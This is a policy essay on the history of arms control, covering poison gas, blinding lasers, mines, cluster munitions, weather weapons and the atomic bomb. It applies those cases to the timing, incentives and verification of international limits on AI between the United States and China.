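The laser protocol defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, which avoids some of these problems because a laser that produced its beam in a new way would still be banned. Negotiators on gas had moved towards the same solution. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, experts at the League of Nations developed the "general purpose criterion", under which a treaty bans a substance according to its intended use. They first set it out in full in a draft of the early 1930s, and it is central to the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993).

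A rule that defines weapons by their purpose guards against unexpected technology better than against bad faith. An inspector can see whether a device is a shell or a cylinder, but may have to infer what its designer intended. A state can also claim that a weapon is meant for use against sensors, then use it against people's eyes.

### Agreements reached after wide use

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas again, this time without reference to projectiles. France, Britain and the Soviet Union reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made the protocol close to a promise not to use gas first. The main belligerents in the Second World War largely refrained from using gas on the battlefield, with Japan's attacks in China the chief exception. Later violations included Egypt's gas attacks in Yemen in the 1960s and the much larger use of gas in the Iran-Iraq War. By the count Watts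 cites, six of the hundreds of armed conflicts in the twentieth century involved chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 finally prohibited production, possession and transfer. The Hoover Institution emphasises that it also created an organisation with intrusive inspection powers. According to the ICRC's *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases*, the convention covers weapons that injure through the toxic and similar properties of a solid, liquid or gaseous chemical. It came 78 years after Ypres, so it counts as a late agreement, but it also belongs to a line of law that began in 1899. Of all the cases, this one best supports the view that a failed early rule can be worth having.

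Anti-personnel mines were used for much longer before states banned them. Both sides in the American Civil War used them, and armies laid hundreds of millions in the Second World War. Mines slow attackers, so fewer soldiers can hold a wide front, but they remain in the ground after the soldiers leave. Reliable estimates put the casualties at more than ten thousand a year. CCW protocols restricted the use of mines, and the Ottawa Convention of 1997 then banned their use, stockpiling, production and transfer, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. Mines still had military value, and the states that decided in 2025 to leave the convention all border Russia.

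Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some don't explode until somebody, often a child, picks them up. Calls for limits began in the early 1970s, after the United States used them heavily in the Vietnam War. The turning point seems to have been Israel's use of up to 4.6 million of the small bombs in Lebanon in 2006. Those that didn't explode at first killed perhaps 265 civilians over the next three years.

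Later in 2006, 26 states asked for a CCW protocol on cluster munitions but failed to get consensus. Norway then began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) identifies four differences from the CCW: the states agreed on the goal before they negotiated, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and admitted civil society groups. The resulting 2008 convention bans cluster munitions completely, and 111 states signed it.

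The United States, Russia and China did not sign the treaty, and both Russia and Ukraine have openly used cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has nevertheless made using them harmful to a state's reputation. That may be so, but concern for reputation was too weak to stop either army in Ukraine. The Oslo Process shows that many states can ban a weapon after decades of use if they are willing to go ahead without its largest users, but it gives much less reason to think that those users will follow.

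Rules made after a weapon's first use can therefore work at least in part, but many people suffered before states agreed on them. Gas had harmed more than a million soldiers by the end of the First World War, and mines and cluster bombs injured civilians for decades while states negotiated.

### Suffering as a source of pressure

Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could show the public photographs of amputees, hospital records and counts of dead children. Such evidence makes an abstract legal dispute urgent and makes governments that defend the weapon look callous. A campaign against a weapon that nobody has used has no victims to show. When states discussed gas shells in 1899, the American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody had proved them inhumane, because nobody had yet developed them.

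Campaigners against a weapon that has not yet been used compare it to weapons that people already abhor. In 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a pamphlet on lasers titled *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, which recalled the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Other opponents pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none blinded them. They could also draw on medical studies and a few accidents. Watts quotes a researcher who heard a popping sound and then saw streams of blood when a laboratory laser struck one eye.

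An analogy of this kind works best when the new injury closely resembles an old one, but it also depends on some sign that the weapon is coming. In his post for the ICRC, Renic attributes much of the change in attitudes towards lasers to technical progress, which had made their sale a real prospect by the early to mid-1990s. The comparison with gas made lasers seem horrifying, but that had not been enough while officials still thought of the weapon as fiction.

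Visible suffering isn't always enough to produce limits, either. German and Italian aircraft destroyed much of Guernica in 1937, causing worldwide outrage, but within a few years the major powers were bombing cities on a far larger scale. Governments fighting for survival or putting down revolts in colonies felt able to disregard the outrage.

### Military usefulness as a rival explanation

Perhaps timing matters little, and states simply give up weapons they do not need. Watts considers effectiveness the most important influence on whether a weapon "tolerates" or "resists" regulation. A weapon is effective in his sense if it can reach targets that others cannot, or if it can decide a war.

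Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons cause terrible burns, but they can reach soldiers in bunkers and caves, and in 1980 states agreed only to restrict their use near civilians. No army depended on weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, such as glass, and states banned them the same year in a one-sentence protocol.

Lamberth and Scharre reach a similar view by weighing a weapon's military value against its "horribleness". Nearly all states have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because these weapons are uniquely valuable to the states that have them.

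The table compares timing with military value. Its ratings of value are rough and mostly follow Watts.

| Rule | Weapon in wide use when states agreed? | Military value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | No | Modest | Partly kept |
| Gas shells, 1899 | No | Unknown | Broken in the First World War |
| Bombing from the air, 1899 and 1907 | No | High by 1907 | Failed |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1936 | Yes | High | Failed |
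| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Yes | Low | Mostly kept, with violations |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No | Low | Kept |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Yes | Moderate | Kept by most parties; major powers outside |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | Moderate | Kept by most parties; major powers outside |

Some early rules succeeded and others failed, and the same is true of late rules. Rules that would have deprived armies of a highly valued weapon failed regardless of when states made them. On this evidence, military value predicts the outcome better than timing does.

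But the two are hard to separate, because people judge a weapon's value largely in hindsight. Historians now say gas was never likely to win the First World War, but commanders who ordered tens of millions of gas shells evidently thought them worth having. If people call a weapon useless because states have given it up, the explanation becomes circular.

Timing also affects how valuable a weapon seems. Before anyone has used it, governments can only forecast its value, and no army depends on it yet. States may even support a ban because they expect the weapon to be very valuable, if they think a rival would benefit most. Britain wanted to restrict bombing in 1907 for that reason, and other powers wanted to restrict the dum-dum bullet because Britain had it.

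Mines and cluster munitions also do not fit the simple version of the theory, since armies valued both and most states banned them anyway. Watts allows for this by naming other influences: a weapon's novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds, how far it upsets the existing military order, and its notoriety. Long campaigns against a weapon can make its notoriety outweigh its usefulness, at least for states that do not expect to need it soon. He also grants that politics, culture and individual personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon.

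Watts finds that states with a widely deployed weapon will sometimes accept limits on its use when they would refuse a ban. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. If both are right, a government that waits to negotiate until a weapon is in wide use may get only a partial limit, which is more likely than a ban to fail in wartime.

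Whether a rule survives in war also depends on what the enemy does. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. It found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War trying not to bomb cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London because of a navigation error, which neither an earlier rule nor a later one would have prevented. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint.

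### The limits of a small set of cases

These comparisons rest on very few cases. Renic's project on the timing of weapons rules, presented at Oxford University, used six. A wider search would find more early rules that held, including those against biological weapons, nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases on the moon. Most of these rules ban things that few governments wanted to do, so they are better evidence of how military value affects whether rules hold than of how timing does.

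The cases are also a selected group, because historians study weapons that somebody tried to regulate and leave out the many others. The omitted weapons include those that armies abandoned without a treaty because they didn't work. Such cases might show that some of the successful bans were unnecessary.

The political climate of the period also matters. The chemical, laser and mine agreements all date from the 1990s. Wan and colleagues, who analysed 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021, count 17 new agreements with independent verification in that decade and none in the next. They attribute the 1990s agreements to a combination of mutual trust and mutual vulnerability around the end of the Cold War. The laser and mine agreements have no formal inspections, but the same climate may have helped them. If so, some of the apparent effect of acting before or after a weapon's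 first use is due to world politics at the time.

The cases are also not independent. The campaign against lasers used memories of gas, and the ban on cluster munitions followed the example of the ban on mines. Eight rules that influenced one another provide less evidence than eight independent cases would, and nobody could calculate from them what percentage of early rules miss.

### Blinding lasers as a precedent for AI

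Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both weapons were considered science fiction for years, and governments took lasers seriously only when a usable version was close. Renic draws this lesson in the ICRC post, though he calls lasers an imperfect analogy in other ways.

His main reservation is that autonomous weapons kill with the same bullets and explosives as other weapons, whereas most governments could see something especially cruel in lasers that blinded people. People object to autonomous weapons because they may fail to tell soldiers from civilians, or because no human has made the decision to kill. These objections may be stronger than the one to lasers, but campaigners can't illustrate them with a photograph.

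By Watts's criteria, autonomous weapons look more like aircraft or submarines than like lasers. Blinding lasers required a line of sight and did little that a rifle could not, whereas armies expect much more from autonomous weapons. Military surgeons already know how to treat the wounds these weapons cause. Armies also tend to accept new weapons that resemble old ones, and AI-guided drones clearly resemble missiles and homing torpedoes.

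The laser negotiators could also isolate what they wanted to ban, because a laser built to blind differs physically from a range-finder. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, observes that AI now runs through sensors, drones, decision-support tools and command networks, and that few states are prepared to prohibit capabilities they regard as the future of warfare. A system that proposes targets to an officer and one that attacks them unaided may run the same software with a different setting, so a test of what the weapon was designed to do would be much harder to apply.

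The way states agreed on the protocol on blinding lasers may be a better guide for AI limits than the weapon itself. States accepted an early ban when it prohibited one specific purpose and left related uses unrestricted. A rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is similarly narrow. A rule against autonomous weapons designed to target people might be too, although armies would lose more by giving up those weapons than they did by giving up blinding lasers.

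The precedent is weakest for general AI models, because their makers do not design them for a single harmful purpose. A ban worded like the laser protocol would cover a model built specifically as a weapon, but not a general model that could do the same damage.

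## Why a leading state seldom accepts limits early

An early ban needs the consent of the leading state, the one closest to building the weapon. Without that consent, the other states can only renounce something they do not have. But the leading state has the most to give up, and it must decide before anyone knows how long its advantage would last.

### How secrecy delays agreement

*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised May 2026) examines secrecy as a possible further reason why early limits are rare. Canfil argues that governments' inability to foresee what a technology will do does not fully explain the shortage, because they have sometimes limited weapons that nobody had yet built.

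A state that is first to explore a promising weapon hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it. Secrecy also makes it hard for either side to judge who is ahead and by how much. The leader sees no close follower and continues its work. By the time it learns that one exists, the technology has usually emerged or entered service, and it is too late for an early agreement. Canfil sets this out in a formal model in which states' choices affect what they learn, and shows how a leader can get caught in a competition it cannot win.

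In this account, early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that has reason to think its lead will be short. Such a state expects a rival to have the weapon soon, so it gives up little by accepting limits on both sides.

In an earlier Harvard seminar, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil described early bans as a hedge by decision-makers who are pessimistic about future threats. On this account, while little is known about a technology, they depend on rival groups of advisers, each with its own institutional reasons to favour more research or less. The advice converges as the technology gets closer, but by then an adversary that has learned to use it may no longer want to negotiate. The 2026 paper focuses on what a government knows about its rival rather than about the technology, but the two explanations fit together fairly well, since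 a government's view of its rival also depends on which advisers it believes.

Canfil supports the theory with original data on early agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. The seminar summary describes early bans as far more common than even supporters of arms control have suggested. The paper still finds that arms control mostly concerns weapons that at least one side already has, so early bans can be more common than people thought and still be a minority. A harder problem is that the theory is mainly about leaders that declined to negotiate, and data on agreements can't show how many early limits states turned down.

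### What the leader stands to lose

Suppose the leader values a lasting lead at 100, losing its lead at −60, and an agreement at 10. These numbers are invented and do not come from Canfil's model. If q is the leader's chance of keeping its lead, the expected value of racing is 100q − 60(1 − q), or 160q − 60. This is less than 10 only when q is below 0.4375, so the leader prefers an agreement only if it thinks its lead has less than about a 44% chance of lasting.

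Secrecy matters because it hides q. If the follower is equally likely to be far behind (q = 0.8) or close (q = 0.2), the average q is 0.5, so the race looks worth 20 and the leader races. But if the follower is in fact close, the race is worth −28, and the leader would have done much better with an agreement. A leader that knew the follower's position beforehand could race if the follower was far behind and sign if it was close, which would raise the leader's expected result from 20 to 39.

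A close follower cannot easily show the leader how close it is. The leader would have little reason to believe its claim, since a distant follower could say the same thing to win concessions. Proof might be dangerous, because rivals may attack a state to stop it from developing a technology that would shift the balance of power (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2024).

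The leader can also speed up, which weakens Canfil's conclusion. If more spending, or cutting off the follower's supplies, raises q from 0.4 to 0.5, the value of the race goes from 4 to 20 and the agreement loses its appeal. During the Second World War, American officials overestimated how close Germany was to an atomic bomb and hurried their own project, though no agreement with Germany was possible then. But in the late 1950s the United States was at peace with the Soviet Union, and fear of an imagined Soviet lead in missiles still led it to build more of them. A government that learns a rival is close will therefore negotiate only if it also doubts that extra effort would restore its lead.

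### Weather weapons and the seabed

In 1946 scientists at General Electric learned to make clouds release their moisture by seeding them with dry ice. According to the magazine Cabinet (2001), American intelligence knew by the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was experimenting with cloud seeding and other kinds of weather control. Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war* recounts that during the war in Vietnam, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds for five years to lengthen the monsoon season there, and that two senators learned the full extent of the operation only at a classified briefing in 1974.

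That July, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev issued a joint statement on the dangers of modifying the environment for military purposes. A U.S. House subcommittee included the statement in the record of its 1974 hearing on a ban. The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) opened for signature in May 1977. Air University's *Geoengineering and Security in the Indo-Pacific* explains that parties promise not to make hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". It also identifies a loophole, since a state can always claim a peaceful purpose.

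The case fits Canfil's theory in one respect. The United States had used the weapon first, but American officials had little reason to expect a lasting lead, because civilian scientists had discovered the method and the Soviets were already working on it. Other explanations are about as good. Cloud seeding had doubtful military value, and the exposure of its use had embarrassed the government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Can Solar Geoengineering Be Used as a Weapon* (2024) attributes ENMOD to the American operation in Vietnam, which would make the convention partly a reaction to use. It was still early in the sense that no army had used such weapons widely.

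The Seabed Treaty of 1971 is a clearer example of banning a weapon before anyone had deployed it. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons, or launchers built for them, on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. But both superpowers already had nuclear missiles on submarines, which could move to avoid attack, unlike a launcher fixed to the seabed.

That makes the treaty weak evidence about leaders and followers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, know of no clear case in which great powers held back from developing an important weapon without having a substitute. Submarines were an excellent substitute for seabed launchers. To show that Canfil's mechanism also played a part, a historian would need records in which American officials expected the Soviets to catch up and favoured the treaty for that reason.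 The earlier version of Canfil's research used the right kind of source, newly declassified government records from seven archives.

### Uncertainty and parity as rival explanations

Other scholars, including the political scientist Oran Young in the late 1980s, have argued that states bargain more easily behind a "veil of uncertainty". When governments can't tell how a rule will affect them, they have reason to prefer one that is fair whatever position they end up in. Once they know who will gain, they bargain for advantage. That would explain why several powers that had accepted the balloon limits in 1899 refused to renew them in 1907.

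The Lowy Institute's *AI's Oppenheimer moment*, by Muhammad Ali Baig and Anum Khan, argues from the history of nuclear arms control that great powers limit a technology only when they are about level in it. The dates partly support this. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up in numbers. But in 1963, when the United States was still well ahead, they had already agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

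The invented numbers show why parity might matter. Suppose the follower also gains 100 by winning and loses 60 by losing, and the agreement is worth 10 to each side. The leader signs only if q, its chance of winning, is below 0.4375, and the follower signs only if q is above 0.5625, so no value of q satisfies both. If the agreement were worth 30 to each side, both would sign when q lay between 0.4375 and 0.5625, a narrow range around even odds.

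Unequal terms can widen that range. When q is 0.7, the race is worth 52 to the leader and −12 to the follower, so both would prefer an agreement worth 55 to the leader and 5 to the follower. The naval treaty of 1922 worked somewhat like this, allowing Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States. A shared danger has a similar effect. If racing also carried an expected loss of 30 for each side that the agreement would prevent, both would prefer the original agreement, worth 10 to each, when q was between 0.375 and 0.625.

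Uncertainty can lead rivals to see their odds as even when they are not equally matched, but only if they recognise how little they know. If each of two rivals gives itself a 60% chance of winning, neither will accept the agreement worth 30, although they can't both be right. Secrecy encourages this kind of error. Young's argument and Canfil's can therefore both be true, because uncertainty makes agreement easier when governments admit they don't know who will win and harder when each assumes that it will.

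The explanations differ most clearly in three situations.

| Situation | Canfil's theory | Veil of uncertainty | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who will lead | Agreement unlikely | Agreement likely | Agreement unlikely |
| The leader is well ahead but learns that its lead will be short | Leader willing | Leader unwilling | Leader unwilling |
| Both sides know that they are level | Agreement possible, but usually late | Agreement harder than before | Agreement likely |

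Treaty dates alone cannot explain why a leading state seldom accepts limits early, because the explanation depends on what officials believed about their rivals when they accepted or refused a limit. The most useful cases would be those where officials' beliefs changed suddenly, for example after a spy defected, while the actual balance between the states stayed the same.

### The atomic bomb as a test

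In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the Allied bomb project, thought the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet government that the project existed before they used the bomb, without handing over technical details. He wanted them to discuss control of the weapon with the Soviets while the countries were still allies, since he expected a dangerous race if the Soviets learned of it only through its use. Churchill was hostile when he met Bohr in May. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic in August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

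In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. The Franck Report warned that secrecy could not protect the American advantage for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack would make international control harder. The government's scientific advisers saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

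American officials disagreed widely about how long their lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, thought another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949.

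The account so far is close to Canfil's, including the divided advice in the seminar version. Secrecy had also failed at its main purpose, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, had passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow. Bohr's proposal would therefore have revealed much less to the Soviets than Roosevelt and Churchill supposed. The leading state overestimated both how well it had kept its secret and how far ahead it was.

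The failure of nuclear talks in 1946 is harder to explain by the leader's reluctance. While the United States was the only nuclear power, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would inspect facilities, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first.

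Emery-Xu and colleagues note that many thinkers of the early nuclear era favoured an international monopoly of this kind. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that such radical proposals became possible because the technology was extremely disruptive and international politics was in crisis. The proposal is evidence against a strict version of the parity claim, at least about the leader's willingness to negotiate. It is less clear how much the United States was offering, because the plan would have kept the American monopoly in place during the transition, and the United States would still have known how to build bombs after giving up its own.

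The Soviet Union, as the follower, had its own reasons to refuse limits. *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel, 2019) argues that the United States was too exhausted after 1945 to threaten a preventive war credibly, but that Moscow feared it might be able to later. The Soviet Union therefore had limited time to build a bomb safely. If it waited until the threat became credible, it would lose its power to demand concessions. Stalin may also have wanted a bomb whatever Washington offered, in which case Bohr's approach would probably have failed as well, though little would have been lost by trying it.

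The nuclear case provides almost no evidence about the veil of uncertainty, because after Hiroshima everyone knew who was ahead. It does suggest that a leader's willingness to accept limits is not enough, because by the time the leader is ready to offer them, the follower may be close enough to prefer finishing its own weapon.

### The American lead in AI

The United States leads in AI and China follows. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Those data run to December 2025, and most estimates since then are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier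 by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American one from the previous December, a gap of about six months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Other measures show almost no gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), describes it as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The measures differ partly because easy tests make the two countries look level, since both score near the maximum. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but when they had to rewrite software tools in another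 programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

Secrecy hides less of a rival's progress today than it did in 1945. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which are the files needed to run them, so CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers and report within about three weeks of the model's release. A release can still surprise the leader. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. British and American government testers soon found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The leader therefore learns about released models quickly, though it may know much less about Chinese laboratories'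 unreleased ones.

If poor information were the main obstacle, this openness should have made the United States more interested in limits. Instead, NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, describes the country as publicly committed to winning the race. One reason may be that a small lead can last a long time. Canfil's theory concerns how long a leader expects to stay ahead, and the United States has stayed about seven months ahead for several years. An official could reasonably conclude that q is well above 44%.

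The United States can also try to lengthen its lead by restricting China's access to chips. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated the lead at about six months and credited it largely to chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He said China produces only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. Officials who think they can close those routes have a reason to put off negotiating, though that reason would weaken if the gap kept shrinking despite the controls. There is some sign of this in cyber skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a British government finding that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

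Sullivan doubted that China was ready for an agreement with the United States on the pace of frontier AI, though he expected the two countries to have to negotiate eventually. A country seven months behind might see a pause as a way to make its inferior position permanent, much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. More generous terms, such as access to the benefits of American models, could make a limit acceptable to China, but they would also reduce what the United States gained from the limit.

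American interest in an early agreement depends heavily on how much a seven-month lead matters. If AI begins to speed up its own development, as MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, the lead might become decisive, and an American government that believed this would have little interest in giving it up. If China could copy each advance before the United States turned it into a lasting advantage, the lead would matter much less, and Canfil's theory would predict more American interest in an early agreement.

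## How early limits can drive work into secrecy

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on an early limit, each would have to wonder what the other was still doing in secret. Some critics argue that an early limit would make this problem worse by making secret work more rewarding when outsiders are least able to detect it, so that dishonest states would carry on after honest ones had stopped.

### The case that early limits reward cheating

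If a limit works, it makes rivals stop, so secret work is worth more than it would be without the limit. In an open race, a breakthrough may put a state a few months ahead. If the others have given up the work, the same breakthrough could put that state years ahead.

A young technology is also hard to police. Armies have not yet built the bases, test ranges and special factories that would reveal a mature weapon, and the scientists who might develop it often use the same equipment as colleagues with peaceful aims. Nobody has set up inspections either, because there has been nothing to inspect. If all this is true, the states that keep developing the technology despite early limits will be those most willing and able to hide their work.

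Suppose a state gains G from secret work if nobody detects it and faces a penalty P if somebody does, and let d be the chance of detection. The state's expected gain from cheating is (1 − d)G − dP, which is positive whenever d is below G/(G + P). To remove that incentive, inspectors would have to raise the chance of detection to at least G/(G + P).

Suppose that P, the penalty for being caught doing secret work, is 50. If G, the gain from doing it undetected, is also 50, a 50% chance of detection is enough to remove the temptation. If G rises to 150 because the rival has stopped work, the required chance rises to 75%. To bring it back to 50%, the other parties would have to triple the penalty.

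The other parties to an agreement may not be able to deter a secret project. Apart from sanctions or war, their main threat is to end the agreement and go back to racing, and the violator would then lose only what it was gaining from the agreement. If they find the project after it has succeeded, even that threat comes too late.

A late limit also makes rivals stop, so the size of G is not by itself a reason against acting early. Whether the limit is a complete ban matters more. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that holding a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less. Early limits often ban things that nobody has yet, whereas a late limit may let each side keep weapons to fall back on.

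### Why governments refuse inspectors

Governments could make detection more likely by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman ask why they so often refuse, even when an agreement would save both sides the cost of arming. In their formal model, one state can arm and the other can watch it with its own spies and satellites, and also with inspectors if the first state allows them.

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. But inspectors who search a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn too much, their government may do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is that inspections not reveal enough to make breaking the agreement worthwhile.

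Together these requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of inspection. Suppose that spies and satellites alone give a 40% chance of detecting a secret project, and that the other state will tolerate enough inspection to raise the chance to 60% at most. An agreement that needs a 50% chance can work if it includes inspectors, but one that needs 75% can't. In the earlier example, the rise in G from 50 to 150 would make agreement impossible.

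Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying. In their account, the obstacle is that inspectors would also see other secrets. They trace this problem through three periods of rivalry that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, for example, governments limited large warships, which spies could count, but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, because verifying those limits would have required inspections.

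The American and Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles show how both sides can narrow the gap between the inspections they require and those they will accept. From 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time. It eventually decided that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. In the second round, it asked for access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also reconsidered after concluding that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

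That change of mind suggests that the right moment may depend on politics as much as on technology. Jane Vaynman has since developed the idea in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to the book's New Books Network page, political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

A state may obstruct inspections even when it is not running a forbidden programme. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Similarly, a state that kept inspectors out of an AI data centre might be hiding a forbidden project or protecting unrelated military work.

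### Which technologies outsiders can monitor

The floor and the ceiling vary between technologies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who explain the variation with two variables. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Low distinguishability raises the floor because outsiders need closer monitoring to detect cheating. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. High integration lowers the ceiling because inspectors are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

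Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed category as they developed, which gives 29 cases. In 16 cases, the technology was distinguishable but widely used, and states often managed some limits by relying on their own intelligence or restricting where inspectors could go. Six were hard to distinguish but had few uses, including nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of an army.

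Vaynman and Volpe place five cases in what they call the dead zone, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no adequate means of verification.

Long-range rockets fit the premise that young technologies are the hardest to police. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States wanted extensive inspections and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

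For satellites, by contrast, the early years were the best time to agree on limits. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a weapon in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

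Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, and relations between the superpowers also affected the results. But the two histories show that monitoring does not always get easier as a technology matures. The case for waiting therefore depends partly on whether the technology is becoming easier or harder to monitor.

The table compares four of their cases with three parts of AI. The AI ratings are rougher because the original set covers complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors.

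| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Widely used? | Record or prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | Several treaties |
| Large warships | Yes | Yes | Treaties that relied on spying |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Space technology since 1970 | No | Yes | Talks failed repeatedly |
| Large clusters of AI chips | They can find the cluster but not easily tell its use | Yes | Fair while training needs large clusters |
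| Trained AI models | No | Yes | Poor |
| Military AI software | No | Yes | Poor for bans on possession |

Single chips would be hard to track. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that manufacturers make millions of them a year, that people can easily move them and that many civilian businesses need them. A cluster of thousands is much easier to spot because it uses a lot of power and needs cooling and special networks. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places such clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to monitor. Outsiders can find the building, but the same machines may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

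Trained models are hard to check because their owners can copy them without building anything, and the same model may write both advertisements and military plans. Military software is no easier to check. Vaynman and Volpe expect the signs of its purpose to lie deep in the code, so an inspector would have to see how the system works, which is what an army most wants to hide. They suggest that governments regulate conduct instead, because outsiders can see the effects of an attack, but they acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage.

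The methods for checking AI agreements are also incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how states use large numbers of chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power consumption. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could start using these three fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work, because much depends on the loyalty of the people in a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until engineers have made substantial progress.

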